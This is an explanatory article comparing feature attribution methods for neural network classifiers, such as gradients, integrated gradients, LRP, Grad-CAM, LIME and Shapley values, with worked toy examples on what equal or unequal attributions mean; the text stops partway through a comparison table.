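# Whether feature attribution maps can show the relative importance of features

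## What an attribution map claims about a feature

A feature attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a coloured overlay on one input to a machine-learning model. Each part of the input has a number, shown by the strength of its colour. People tend to read strong colour as meaning that a part mattered a lot to the model's prediction, and faint colour as meaning that it mattered little. Researchers make these maps for photographs, X-rays, sentences and tables of data.

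An attribution map gives each feature of a model's input a number, called its attribution. A feature can be a pixel, a region of an image, a word or a table column. It is hard to say exactly what to conclude from a bright patch, because a feature can "matter" in several senses, and even in very small models it can matter in one sense but not in another.

### From class scores to a map

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. An image classifier is typically a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out one number for each class it can recognise, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". That number is the class score, or logit, and it has no fixed scale. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into class probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all n classes:

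P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_n))

Here S_c is the score of class c and P_c is its probability. Because the denominator of P_c includes every class's score, P_c can rise without S_c rising. With two classes at scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. If the second class's score falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 88%, though its score is still 2. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used scores rather than probabilities for this reason when generating images to typify a class, and it also based its saliency maps, among the earliest for deep networks, on class scores. A map of a class's score therefore explains a different quantity from a map of its probability, even for the same image and network.

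The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* compares attribution maps for a photograph of a dog guarding a copy of the book. A network trained to distinguish 1,000 classes ranks "Greyhound" first, at 35%. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, which both use the slope of the score at each pixel, highlight the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network, highlights only the area of the book. Anyone who trusted the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the network classified the image as a greyhound because of the book.

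Molnar complains that nobody has a correct answer to compare attribution maps with when deciding which one is right. A more basic problem is that the maps may not measure the same thing.

### Four senses of "important"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what would have to be true for a feature to have no importance. They find several defensible answers, among them that the model's output does not depend on the feature, that the feature adds no information about the outcome, and that predictions get no worse without it. They treat these as separate scientific questions, so a method that does well on one has not failed if it does badly on another. Four senses of importance matter for reading a map, and a model with two features is enough to distinguish most of them. Suppose the model's score is 3a + 1b and the input is a = 1 and b = 5, so the score is 8.

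Sensitivity is how much the score changes when the feature changes slightly. Suppose raising a by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while raising b by the same amount raises it by 0.1. By this standard a is three times as important as b, whatever their values. Simonyan and colleagues used this reasoning. In a linear model, they took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. For a deep network, they used the slope of the score at the given image, because the network behaves roughly like a linear model close to that image.

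Contribution is the part of the score that the feature supplies. Here a supplies 3 × 1 = 3 and b supplies 1 × 5 = 5, so b has the larger contribution even though a has the larger weight, 3 against 1. For the same model and input, a map of weights and a map of contributions would therefore rank the two features in opposite orders.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Their model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar therefore adds more in the second. But with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000, an error inconsistent with its own total). Ancona and colleagues call the weight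 a "local" attribution and the weight times the input a "global" one, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the two terms.

Sensitivity and contribution have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. Sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. Changing a feature's units therefore changes its sensitivity but not its contribution. If we measure a in tenths, its value becomes 10 and its weight 0.3, so b now has the larger weight, but the contributions are still 3 and 5. Comparing slopes is fair for pixels, which share a scale, but not for age in years and income in dollars. Even with a shared scale, slopes are misleading if the goal is to measure contributions. In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network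 Feature Attribution* (2024), plain gradient methods gave the linear features a relevance of about one regardless of how much each had added to the prediction.

A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline, the input chosen to stand for absent features. Saying that b contributes 5 means comparing b = 5 with b = 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices of baseline: all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of the image. Suppose the average input is a = 0 and b = 4. Against that baseline, a contributes 3 and b only 1, so the order flips again even though the model hasn't changed. The total also falls from 8 to 4, because the baseline itself now has a score of 4.

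A feature's removal effect is the change in the output when the feature is taken out, usually by replacing it with the baseline value. It is one kind of influence, the change in a stated output when a feature is changed or removed in a stated way. Many researchers treat removal effect as the natural meaning of importance, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses a definition of this type to construct its correct answers. In the linear score with a zero baseline, each feature's removal effect equals its contribution. The score drops by 3 without a and by 5 without b.

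That agreement is easy to break outside linear models. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses a model whose output is the larger of two features, both equal to 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so each has a removal effect of zero, even though together they account for the whole output. Sensitivity and removal effect can also differ sharply. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, but setting x to zero reduces the output to zero. Raskutti and colleagues state that a feature the model ignores everywhere has a slope of zero at every input, but a slope of zero at one input does not show that the model ignores the feature.

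Finally, reliance concerns many inputs at once. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as the model's error after a feature is scrambled (its values are swapped between inputs) divided by the error before. A value of 2 means that the error doubles, and a value of 1 means no reliance. In the 3a + 1b example, if b equals 5 in every input, scrambling b changes nothing, so reliance on b is 1 even though b adds 5 points to every score. A map of one input cannot show this, because reliance depends on how b varies across inputs.

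Relying on a feature is also different from needing it. The predictive sense of importance in *Null importance* compares the best model that has the feature with the best model that lacks it. A network may rely heavily on a watermark even though another network achieves the same accuracy without using it.

### Three readings of a highlight

Even with the sense fixed, a person can take more or less from the colours.

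The most modest reading of an attribution map is that the highlighted features mattered and the rest did not. Some methods provide only this information. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes explanations that select k features without distinguishing among them. The choice of k matters because a small k can miss features that the model used, while a large one can make them hard to pick out among features that it did not use.

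If we read the map as a ranking, we make a further claim, that the brighter of two features mattered more. From the start, the stated aim of Simonyan and colleagues was to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score.

On the strongest reading, the ratio reading, a feature with twice the attribution mattered twice as much. People want this from attributions. Sarpong and Commey describe a user who asks which features mattered "and by how much", and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) treats an attribution as both ranking features and weighing them. Wang and colleagues show the difference between ranking and weighing with the score 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Any method that gives x₁ the larger attribution has the order right, even if it gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂, but the proportions are right only if the ratio is near 2 to 1.

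A map that is correct under a stronger reading is also correct under the weaker ones. If the true contributions are 3 and 5, as in the linear score, a map with the values 6 and 10 is correct under all three readings. A map with the values 1 and 100 ranks the features correctly but gets their ratio wrong. A map with the values 5 and 3 correctly selects both features but gets their ranking and ratio wrong.

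Under the ranking reading, "equal highlighting means equal influence" asserts a tie, meaning that neither feature mattered more than the other. This already goes beyond "brighter means more", which could hold for a coarse map that gives the same colour to features of somewhat different influence. Under the ratio reading, it asserts that the features' influence has a ratio of one to one. Wang and colleagues extend this requirement to groups, so that removing either of two sets of pixels with the same total attribution should change the output equally. Ten faint pixels can then balance one bright one. Their model that outputs the larger of two features shows how much stronger this requirement is. Suppose each feature has an attribution of one half. The tie is correct because removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged. The proportions are wrong because they imply that removing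 both features has twice the effect of removing one, which would still be no effect. Removing both actually takes away the whole output.

Readers still need to know which sense of importance a map uses before they compare features with it. In the linear score 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3, each feature contributes 3, so a contribution map accurately gives them the same colour. But a small change in a moves the score three times as far as the same change in b, so a reader would be wrong to infer from the map that changing either feature has the same effect.

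Different senses of importance may also explain part of the well-known disagreement between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Six methods with conflicting orders cannot all be right in the same sense, though some could be right in different senses. That doesn't help a person who has only one map and isn't told which sense applies to it.

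### What hangs on it in an artefact check

The most cited success of attribution maps is the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a watermark, reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). According to the summary in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a public image collection, had a watermark in the lower left corner, and the classifier failed when the watermark was absent. Organisers and entrants of the competition based on those pictures had overlooked the watermarks for years. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that a map can, in the extreme case, expose such a fault from a single test image.

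Zhou and colleagues describe a medical version, in which X-rays come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the centre stamps the time in the top-left corner of its images. Since the centre sees far more cancer, a network can learn to predict cancer from the stamp. A developer who knows about the stamp can compare predictions with and without it, so she needs a map only for artefacts that nobody thought of.

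Suppose her map shows the lungs brightly and the stamp faintly. Read as a selection, the map means that the stamp played some part and she should investigate. Read as a ranking, it means that the lungs played a larger part. To decide that the stamp is too minor to bother with, she needs the ratio reading, in the sense of reliance, because she is worried about all future patients. If a feature with a large effect can appear faint, she may release a network that relies on time stamps. She may also spend months repairing a network that never relied on them, if a feature with no effect can appear bright.

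Recent evidence suggests that the second mistake may occur in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the same watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The first group learned to rely on the watermark, and its score on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution its area received, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

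This counts most directly against using maps as evidence of what a network relies on. It is weaker evidence against using them to show what influenced the score for a single picture, because a network trained without watermarks may still react to one. The performance of the networks from the clean condition fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures carried the mark. So a map that highlights the watermark might accurately show what changed one score without reliably showing what the network had learned.

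Once the output, the baseline and the meaning of "influence" are fixed, the question for any attribution method is therefore whether, of two parts of the same input, the one with the larger attribution has the larger influence, and whether parts with equal attributions have equal influence.

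## How each method computes a feature's value

Suppose that a classifier's score for "cat" depends on three parts of a picture: ears (e), whiskers (w) and a collar (k). Each part has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the score is

f = 4(e + w − ew) + 2k

Ears or whiskers alone add 4 points, and both together also add only 4, because the term −ew cancels the second 4. The collar always adds 2. The score is 6 with all three parts and 0 with none. The formula also works for the values between 0 and 1 that several methods need, such as a value for half-faded ears.

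For this picture, some attribution methods give the ears 0 and the collar 2, so only the collar would be bright on the map. Others give all three parts 2. The values differ because the methods measure different things, which also affects whether the values add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline (here 6 − 0 = 6), a property called completeness.

### The plain gradient and gradient times input

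The plain gradient gives each feature the slope of the score at the actual input:

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The method in *Saliency Maps* runs the image through the network, works backwards from the class score to find its slope with respect to each pixel (how fast the score changes as the pixel changes), and colours the pixels by that slope, with or without its sign. For the cat picture, the slope for ears is 4(1 − w), which is 0 because the whiskers are present. The slope for whiskers is 4(1 − e), also 0, and the slope for the collar is 2. The values for (e, w, k) are (0, 0, 2).

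The values are in points of score per unit of input, and they do not satisfy completeness. If two features have equal values, the same tiny change to either would change the score equally. This is true of the ears and whiskers here, since slightly fading either one does not change the score while the other is intact.

Raw slopes are noisy in real networks, so SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added. *Saliency Maps* repeats the advice to use about 50 copies and noise of 10–20% of the pixel range. If SmoothGrad averages the signed slopes, the cat picture still gets (0, 0, 2), because positive and negative slopes cancel. If it averages their absolute values, as in Sarpong and Commey's version, noise of 15% gives the ears and whiskers about 0.48 each, which makes them look about a quarter as important as the collar.

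Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

R_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

All three parts have the value 1, so the result is again (0, 0, 2), but the unit is now points of score. If two features get equal results, removing either would change the score by the same amount, provided its slope stayed constant down to zero. Each slope does stay constant in the cat picture as its part is removed, because it depends only on the other parts. The ears' slope stays at 0 while the ears alone fade away, and it rises only if the whiskers fade too. The results don't generally add up to the score difference, but they do for linear scores and, as follows from results by Ancona and colleagues, for networks of rectified linear units without bias terms. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to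 its inputs.

Multiplying by the input also makes the result depend on which number represents an absent feature. Suppose a programmer codes an absent collar as 1 and a present one as 2, and changes the last term of the score to 2(k − 1). The predictions and slope stay the same, but the collar's value doubles to 4. *Saliency Maps* describes a similar experiment on real networks, in which researchers added the same shift to every image and adjusted the first layer to cancel it. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but attribution maps changed.

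### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes. It needs an explicit baseline x′:

R_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes gradually from the baseline to the real input. The method averages each feature's slope over these stages and multiplies the average by how much the feature changed. If the baseline is an empty picture, all three parts have the value α at stage α. The slope for ears is then 4(1 − α), which falls steadily from 4 to 0 and averages 2, so ears get 2. Whiskers get 2 in the same way, and the collar gets 2 because its slope is always 2. The three values add up to 6.

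In practice, a program adds up slopes at a finite number of stages. Twenty stages give the cat picture (1.9, 1.9, 2), a total of 5.8. A single stage gives (0, 0, 2), the same as gradient times input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 stages usually bring the total within 5% of the correct total, and advises developers to check the total and add stages if it is off. The paper's machine-translation example needed 100 to 1,000 stages.

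Averaging gradients fixes the main problem with the plain gradient, which is close to zero for a feature whose effect has levelled off. In the one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the plain gradient at x = 2 is 0, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the feature a value of 1, the full change in output.

Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, apart from the error introduced by using a finite number of steps, because the slope at each small step along the path, multiplied by the size of the step, adds up to the total change in the score. The attributions are in the same units as the score, so they can be described as shares of the change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each attribution as contributing to a portion of the change. In a chemistry network in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*,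 pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction score for one molecule, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

But completeness fixes only the total. If the ears fade in first, then the whiskers, then the collar, the ears get 4 points, the whiskers 0 and the collar 2. If the whiskers come first, they get the 4 instead. Both results add up to 6, as does the straight fade's (2, 2, 2). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the straight fade by proving that it is the only single path that preserves symmetry, meaning that it always gives equal values to two features that play interchangeable roles in the function, provided that the two are also equal in the input and equal in the baseline.

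That proof supports the equal values for the ears and whiskers, because swapping them leaves the formula unchanged. It doesn't cover the ears and collar, whose values match only because their average slopes happen to be equal. The collar's slope was 2 throughout, while the ears' slope began at 4 and ended at 0. Equal values from integrated gradients mean equal shares of the total along this path, and a reader can't tell from the map whether two features are interchangeable in the formula or just have the same average slope.

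Unexpected ties can still help developers find faults in a network. In one of the chemistry networks, several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The developers found that the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The equal values were correct, because atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond did contribute identically.

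### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015. It starts with the class score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The amount R_j at each unit j goes to the units i below it in proportion to what they supplied:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) × R_j

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), ε also absorbs some of the relevance when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory.

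LRP works on layers, so the cat score needs a network. This one gives the right score for every combination of parts:

f = 4·ReLU(e + w) − 4·ReLU(e + w − 1) + 2k

When all the features are present, the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, and the score is 8 − 4 + 2 = 6. LRP therefore assigns 8 to the first unit, −4 to the second and 2 to the collar. The ears and whiskers contribute equally to the first unit, so each gets 4 from it. The second unit receives 1 from the ears, 1 from the whiskers and −1 from its bias.

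The next step depends on whether the rule includes the bias. Ancona and colleagues include it in the denominator, which is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The ears and whiskers each get −4 from the second unit, so each total is 4 − 4 = 0. The remaining 4 points go to the bias. The result is (0, 0, 2), which agrees with their proof that ε-LRP equals gradient times input whenever all the units are ReLUs. The basic rule in Sarpong and Commey's survey leaves biases out, so the ears and whiskers each get −2 from the second unit. Each total is then 4 − 2 = 2, and the result is (2, 2, 2).

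A different network can compute the same score:

f = 4 − 4·ReLU(1 − e − w) + 2k

Now the ReLU outputs 0 for the full picture. If biases don't count, only the collar contributed to the output, so it receives all 6 points and the values are (0, 0, 6). The same rule thus gives (2, 2, 2) for one network and (0, 0, 6) for the other, even though both networks have identical scores for every combination of the parts. Both sets of values add up to 6.

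Papers disagree on whether LRP depends on such implementation details. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a pair of equivalent networks with different LRP values, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accepts that LRP depends on implementation. Sarpong and Commey's table of gradient methods lists the standard LRP rules as independent of it. The cat networks suggest that both positions can be right. LRP equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function, when biases count and all units are ReLUs, but it depends on the network's wiring when biases don't count.

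LRP has a property called conservation, which *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) calls analogous to completeness. The values in each layer add up to the class score, without subtracting a baseline's score, unless biases or ε absorb some of it. The values are again in points of score. Equal values for two features mean that equal amounts flowed back to them under one rule through one network. This is harder to translate into a statement about the picture than any of the meanings above.

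### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (2017) doesn't go back as far as the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records where in the image one learned detector responded. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each grid m, the average slope of the class score over the grid's Z positions, and then adds up the weighted grids:

α_m = (1/Z) × Σ_uv ∂f/∂A_m(u,v)

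L(u,v) = max(0, Σ_m α_m × A_m(u,v))

A_m(u,v) is the response of detector m at position (u,v). The maximum removes negative results, and the software then rescales the map and enlarges it to fit the picture.

In the cat example, a grid has four positions, which hold the ears, the whiskers, the collar and some background. Three detectors each respond with 1 at their own part and 0 elsewhere, and the network gets e, w and k by adding up each detector's grid. The slope is 0 at every position of the ear and whisker grids and 2 at every position of the collar grid, so the map is 2 at the collar and 0 everywhere else.

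If the network took each detector's maximum instead of its sum, the score would be unchanged, but the collar's slope would be 2 at one position and 0 at the other three. The average slope and the collar's value would both drop to 0.5. The unit is therefore points of score multiplied by a factor that depends on how the network pools its grids, and completeness does not hold.

Averaging the slopes can also create ties. Suppose a detector responds with a value of 1 at the only two places on a grid, and the score has a slope of 4 at the first and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM gives both places a value of 2. HiResCAM, a later variant that skips the averaging, gives them 4 and 0. Equal Grad-CAM values mean that the weighted detectors were equally active at both places, even if the score depended on only one place.

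### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion is the most direct method, because it simply records each feature's removal effect:

R_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Without the ears, the cat picture still scores 4 + 2 = 6, so occlusion gives the ears 0. The whiskers get 0 for the same reason. Without the collar, the picture scores 4, so the collar gets 2. The values are (0, 0, 2), in points of score, and their sum is 4 less than completeness requires. Two features have equal values exactly when replacing either one alone changes the score by the same amount. This makes occlusion the easiest of these methods to interpret, as long as readers don't apply its values to groups of features.

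On photographs, people usually cover a patch of pixels at a time, so they also have to choose the patch size. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. Occlusion is also slow because the model has to run again for every patch. Ancona and colleagues mention such analyses taking hours for a single image.

LIME switches off many features at once and fits a simple formula to the results. It makes copies of the input with random parts missing, records the score of each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and looks for the linear formula g that fits best:

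minimise Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with g(z) = c + Σ_i R_i z_i

Here z lists which parts a copy contains, π(z) is that copy's weight, c is a constant and Ω is a penalty that favours formulas with few terms. The coefficients R_i are the attributions.

The cat example has three parts, so there are only eight possible copies and we can use all of them. If we leave out the penalty and divide a copy's weight by 3 for each missing part, the best formula is g = 2.25 + 1e + 1w + 2k, which gives the values (1, 1, 2). The formula gives 6.25 for the full picture, close to the true score of 6, but 2.25 for the empty picture, which has a true score of 0. Completeness doesn't hold, because the values add up to 4 while the true scores differ by 6.

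The user chooses the weights, though. The same calculation gives (2, 2, 2) if every copy counts equally, and approaches (0, 0, 2) if copies with missing parts count for almost nothing. So LIME can present the collar as equal to the ears, twice as important or many times as important, depending on the weights, which the map doesn't display. LIME measures values in points of score per part switched on. Without the penalty, two equal values in this example mean that adding either part raised the score by the same amount on average over the weighted copies.

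### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on dividing the winnings of a group of players. Imagine adding the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score rises as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise. With d features, the formula is

R_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

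Three parts can be added in six orders. The ears add 4 points to the score in the three orders where they come before the whiskers and nothing in the other three, so they average 2. The whiskers also average 2, and the collar adds 2 in every order, so all three values are 2 points. Completeness holds because the rises in each order add up to 6, and so do the values. Two features with equal values raised the score equally on average over all orders, although they may have done so in very different ways.

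Each order of adding features is a path from the baseline to the input that changes one feature at a time, which is why Shapley values and integrated gradients are often similar. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example where they differ: the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path used by integrated gradients, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it receives all the credit and the result is (1, 0). With Shapley values, the credit goes to whichever feature changes second, because that change raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Averaging over both orders gives (½, ½). The paper regards a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective.

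Calculating Shapley values exactly requires 2^d scores for d features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey. Programs instead sample the orders in which features are added, or use KernelSHAP, which runs a LIME-style regression with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. If KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the feature combinations, the result is an estimate, and a small difference between two features may be sampling error.

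Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder. The interventional version replaces absent features with values from a baseline or from other data. The conditional version averages the score over inputs that match the features present. Suppose a second classifier has the score 4e and ignores whiskers, and half of all pictures show both ears and whiskers while the other half show neither. The average score is 2, so a picture with ears, which scores 4, has 2 points to divide between the features. The interventional version gives the ears 2 and the whiskers 0. The conditional version gives each 1, because seeing whiskers is enough to know that the ears are there. Two features can therefore have equal conditional values because they are equally informative, even though the model uses only one.

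### Why the answers differ

| Method | Ears | Whiskers | Collar | Sum | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Only in special cases, such as linear scores |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| LRP, biases counted | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No, biases keep the rest |
| LRP, biases left out, first network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
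| LRP, biases left out, second network | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Grad-CAM, summed grids | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| LIME, weight divided by 3 per missing part | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |

For most of these methods, the ears' value is 4 × (1 − the average presence of the whiskers during the calculation), because the ears matter only to the extent that the whiskers are missing. The plain gradient and occlusion keep the whiskers fully present, so the ears get 4 × (1 − 1) = 0. Integrated gradients fades the whiskers in together with the ears, so the whiskers are half present on average and the ears get 2. The Shapley calculation adds the whiskers before the ears in half of the orders, which also gives 2. In the weighted LIME sample, the whiskers are present three quarters of the time, which gives 1. All of these methods give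 the collar 2, because its effect doesn't depend on the other parts.

This is an interaction, and the methods agree when a model has no interactions or curved responses. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and single-feature occlusion from a zero baseline all give the same values for a linear model. They also found this agreement in a very shallow network that judged film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others.

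Their example with a handwritten zero shows the opposite case. Integrated gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A person might prefer the integrated gradients map, since a blank centre is a good sign of a zero. When they replaced pixels one at a time in the order of each map, the occlusion order changed the score faster at first, but the integrated gradients order had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that each central pixel matters little alone but many together matter a lot, as with the ears and whiskers.

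### How the baseline changes the values

Every method in the table that requires a baseline used the empty picture. If the baseline for integrated gradients is instead a picture with only whiskers, which scores 4, there are 2 points left to explain. The values become (0, 0, 2), because the ears add nothing to a picture that already has whiskers. If the baseline is a collar on an empty background, the values are (2, 2, 0), so the collar doesn't appear on the map.

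Some methods average the results over many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains that with random baselines, completeness means that the values add up to the input's score minus the baselines' mean score. Using all eight combinations of parts as baselines gives the cat picture the values (0.5, 0.5, 1), which add up to 6 − 4 = 2. The collar's value is now twice that of the ears, although the two were equal when the baseline was the empty picture.

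The collar disappeared in the second case because of the factor (x_i − x_i′) in the formula. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, this distance and the accumulated slopes. When the distance is zero, the attribution is zero, however steep the slopes. A black pixel therefore gets zero attribution with a black baseline, even if the network recognises the animal by its black nose. A white baseline would give the same pixel the largest possible distance. Sarpong and Commey add that a zero baseline mixes up a feature's importance to the model with its difference from zero, and they cite work in which zero and average baselines disagreed about the sign of most features.

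*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that scores near zero and also conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition is needed because tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and traces of that image would then show up in the attributions. According to the paper, a black image and random noise both meet the two conditions for object recognition. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for molecule networks, justifies its all-zero baseline by checking that all 14 of its networks predict no pattern for that input. That check supports the total of the attributions, but it doesn't justify a baseline of zero for a feature whose normal value is zero.

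The baseline that represents an absent feature depends on the kind of data. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tissue, argues that a zero baseline may carry an unintended meaning for the network and that an average one tends to favour the more common class. For slides with tumours, it uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. The map then explains why the slide differs from healthy tissue, which is probably closer to what a pathologist wants to know. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers having to choose a baseline an advantage, because the choice specifies the comparison being explained. It also warns about baselines that could never occur, such as an average state a physical system never passes through.

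The choice of baseline can have a large effect on real maps. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with a measure called DiffID, which is higher when the network responds very differently to the pixels a map ranks highest and lowest. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score, from 0.156 with black to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The scores for the paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

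### Recalibrating path methods

If no single baseline suits every pixel, a method could choose a separate baseline for each one. *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, ICLR 2023) proposes a way to do this for integrated gradients and related methods, and calls the baselines "references".

Some attribution methods are recommended because their pixel values add up to the score difference. Their maps often flip between positive and negative values from one pixel to the next, even within a uniform region, so people drop the signs to make the maps readable. The values then no longer add up to the score difference, and a pixel with −5 outranks one with +3 even though it counted against the class.

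Their explanation is that many of the points between the reference and the input are unsuitable. For each pixel, a suitable reference should lie in a direction that lowers the class score, because that is a reasonable stand-in for the absence of the feature. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the references that the existing method already uses, such as random noise or training images, and compute slopes at points between each reference and the input.
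2. For each pixel and each point, multiply the slope by the distance from the point to the input.
3. Keep the point for that pixel if the product is positive, and discard it otherwise.
4. Average the products that remain and scale the result.

For each reference, a version that needs less computation averages the slopes along the whole line and keeps the reference for a pixel only if the resulting attribution is positive.

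Yang and colleagues applied this to five existing methods, limiting each to 50 gradient calculations per ImageNet photograph. On DiffID, with two standard networks, recalibration improved all five by what they describe as a large margin, whether the original maps kept or dropped the signs of the attributions. They report the largest gains for methods that use noise or deliberately misleading images as references. Recalibration also generally helped when they retrained networks on images containing only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels, and when they compared summed attributions with the effect of removing random groups of pixels. The version that uses less computation did worse than the full one on VGG-16, the older of the two networks.

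These results support recalibrated maps mainly as rankings. The case for reading them as proportions is weaker, and recalibration may even hurt it. Suppose a pixel gets 3 from one reference and −1 from another. The usual average is 1, but the version that needs less computation discards the −1, leaving an average of 3 before any scaling. If nothing else changes, the map's total is now 2 too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks violating completeness. Because the method keeps only positive products, the recalibrated map also can no longer show that a feature counted against the class.

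## Why features with equal values can have unequal influence

For the cat picture, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the ears, the whiskers and the collar 2 points each, so an attribution map would colour all three alike. Now take a second classifier, with the score

g = 4ew + 2k

The first classifier, f = 4(e + w − ew) + 2k, adds 4 points when it finds ears or whiskers, while the second adds 4 points only when it finds both. Both classifiers give the full picture a score of 6 and the empty picture a score of 0.

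In g, the ears add nothing if they arrive before the whiskers and 4 points if they arrive after them, so their Shapley value is 2. As the picture fades in from the baseline, the slope for the ears climbs from 0 to 4, so integrated gradients also gives them 2. The same goes for the whiskers, and the collar hasn't changed. The values are (2, 2, 2) again, and the two classifiers get identical maps. They respond very differently when parts go missing:

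| Parts removed | Sum of their values | Points lost in f | Points lost in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Collar | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ears and whiskers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ears and collar | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

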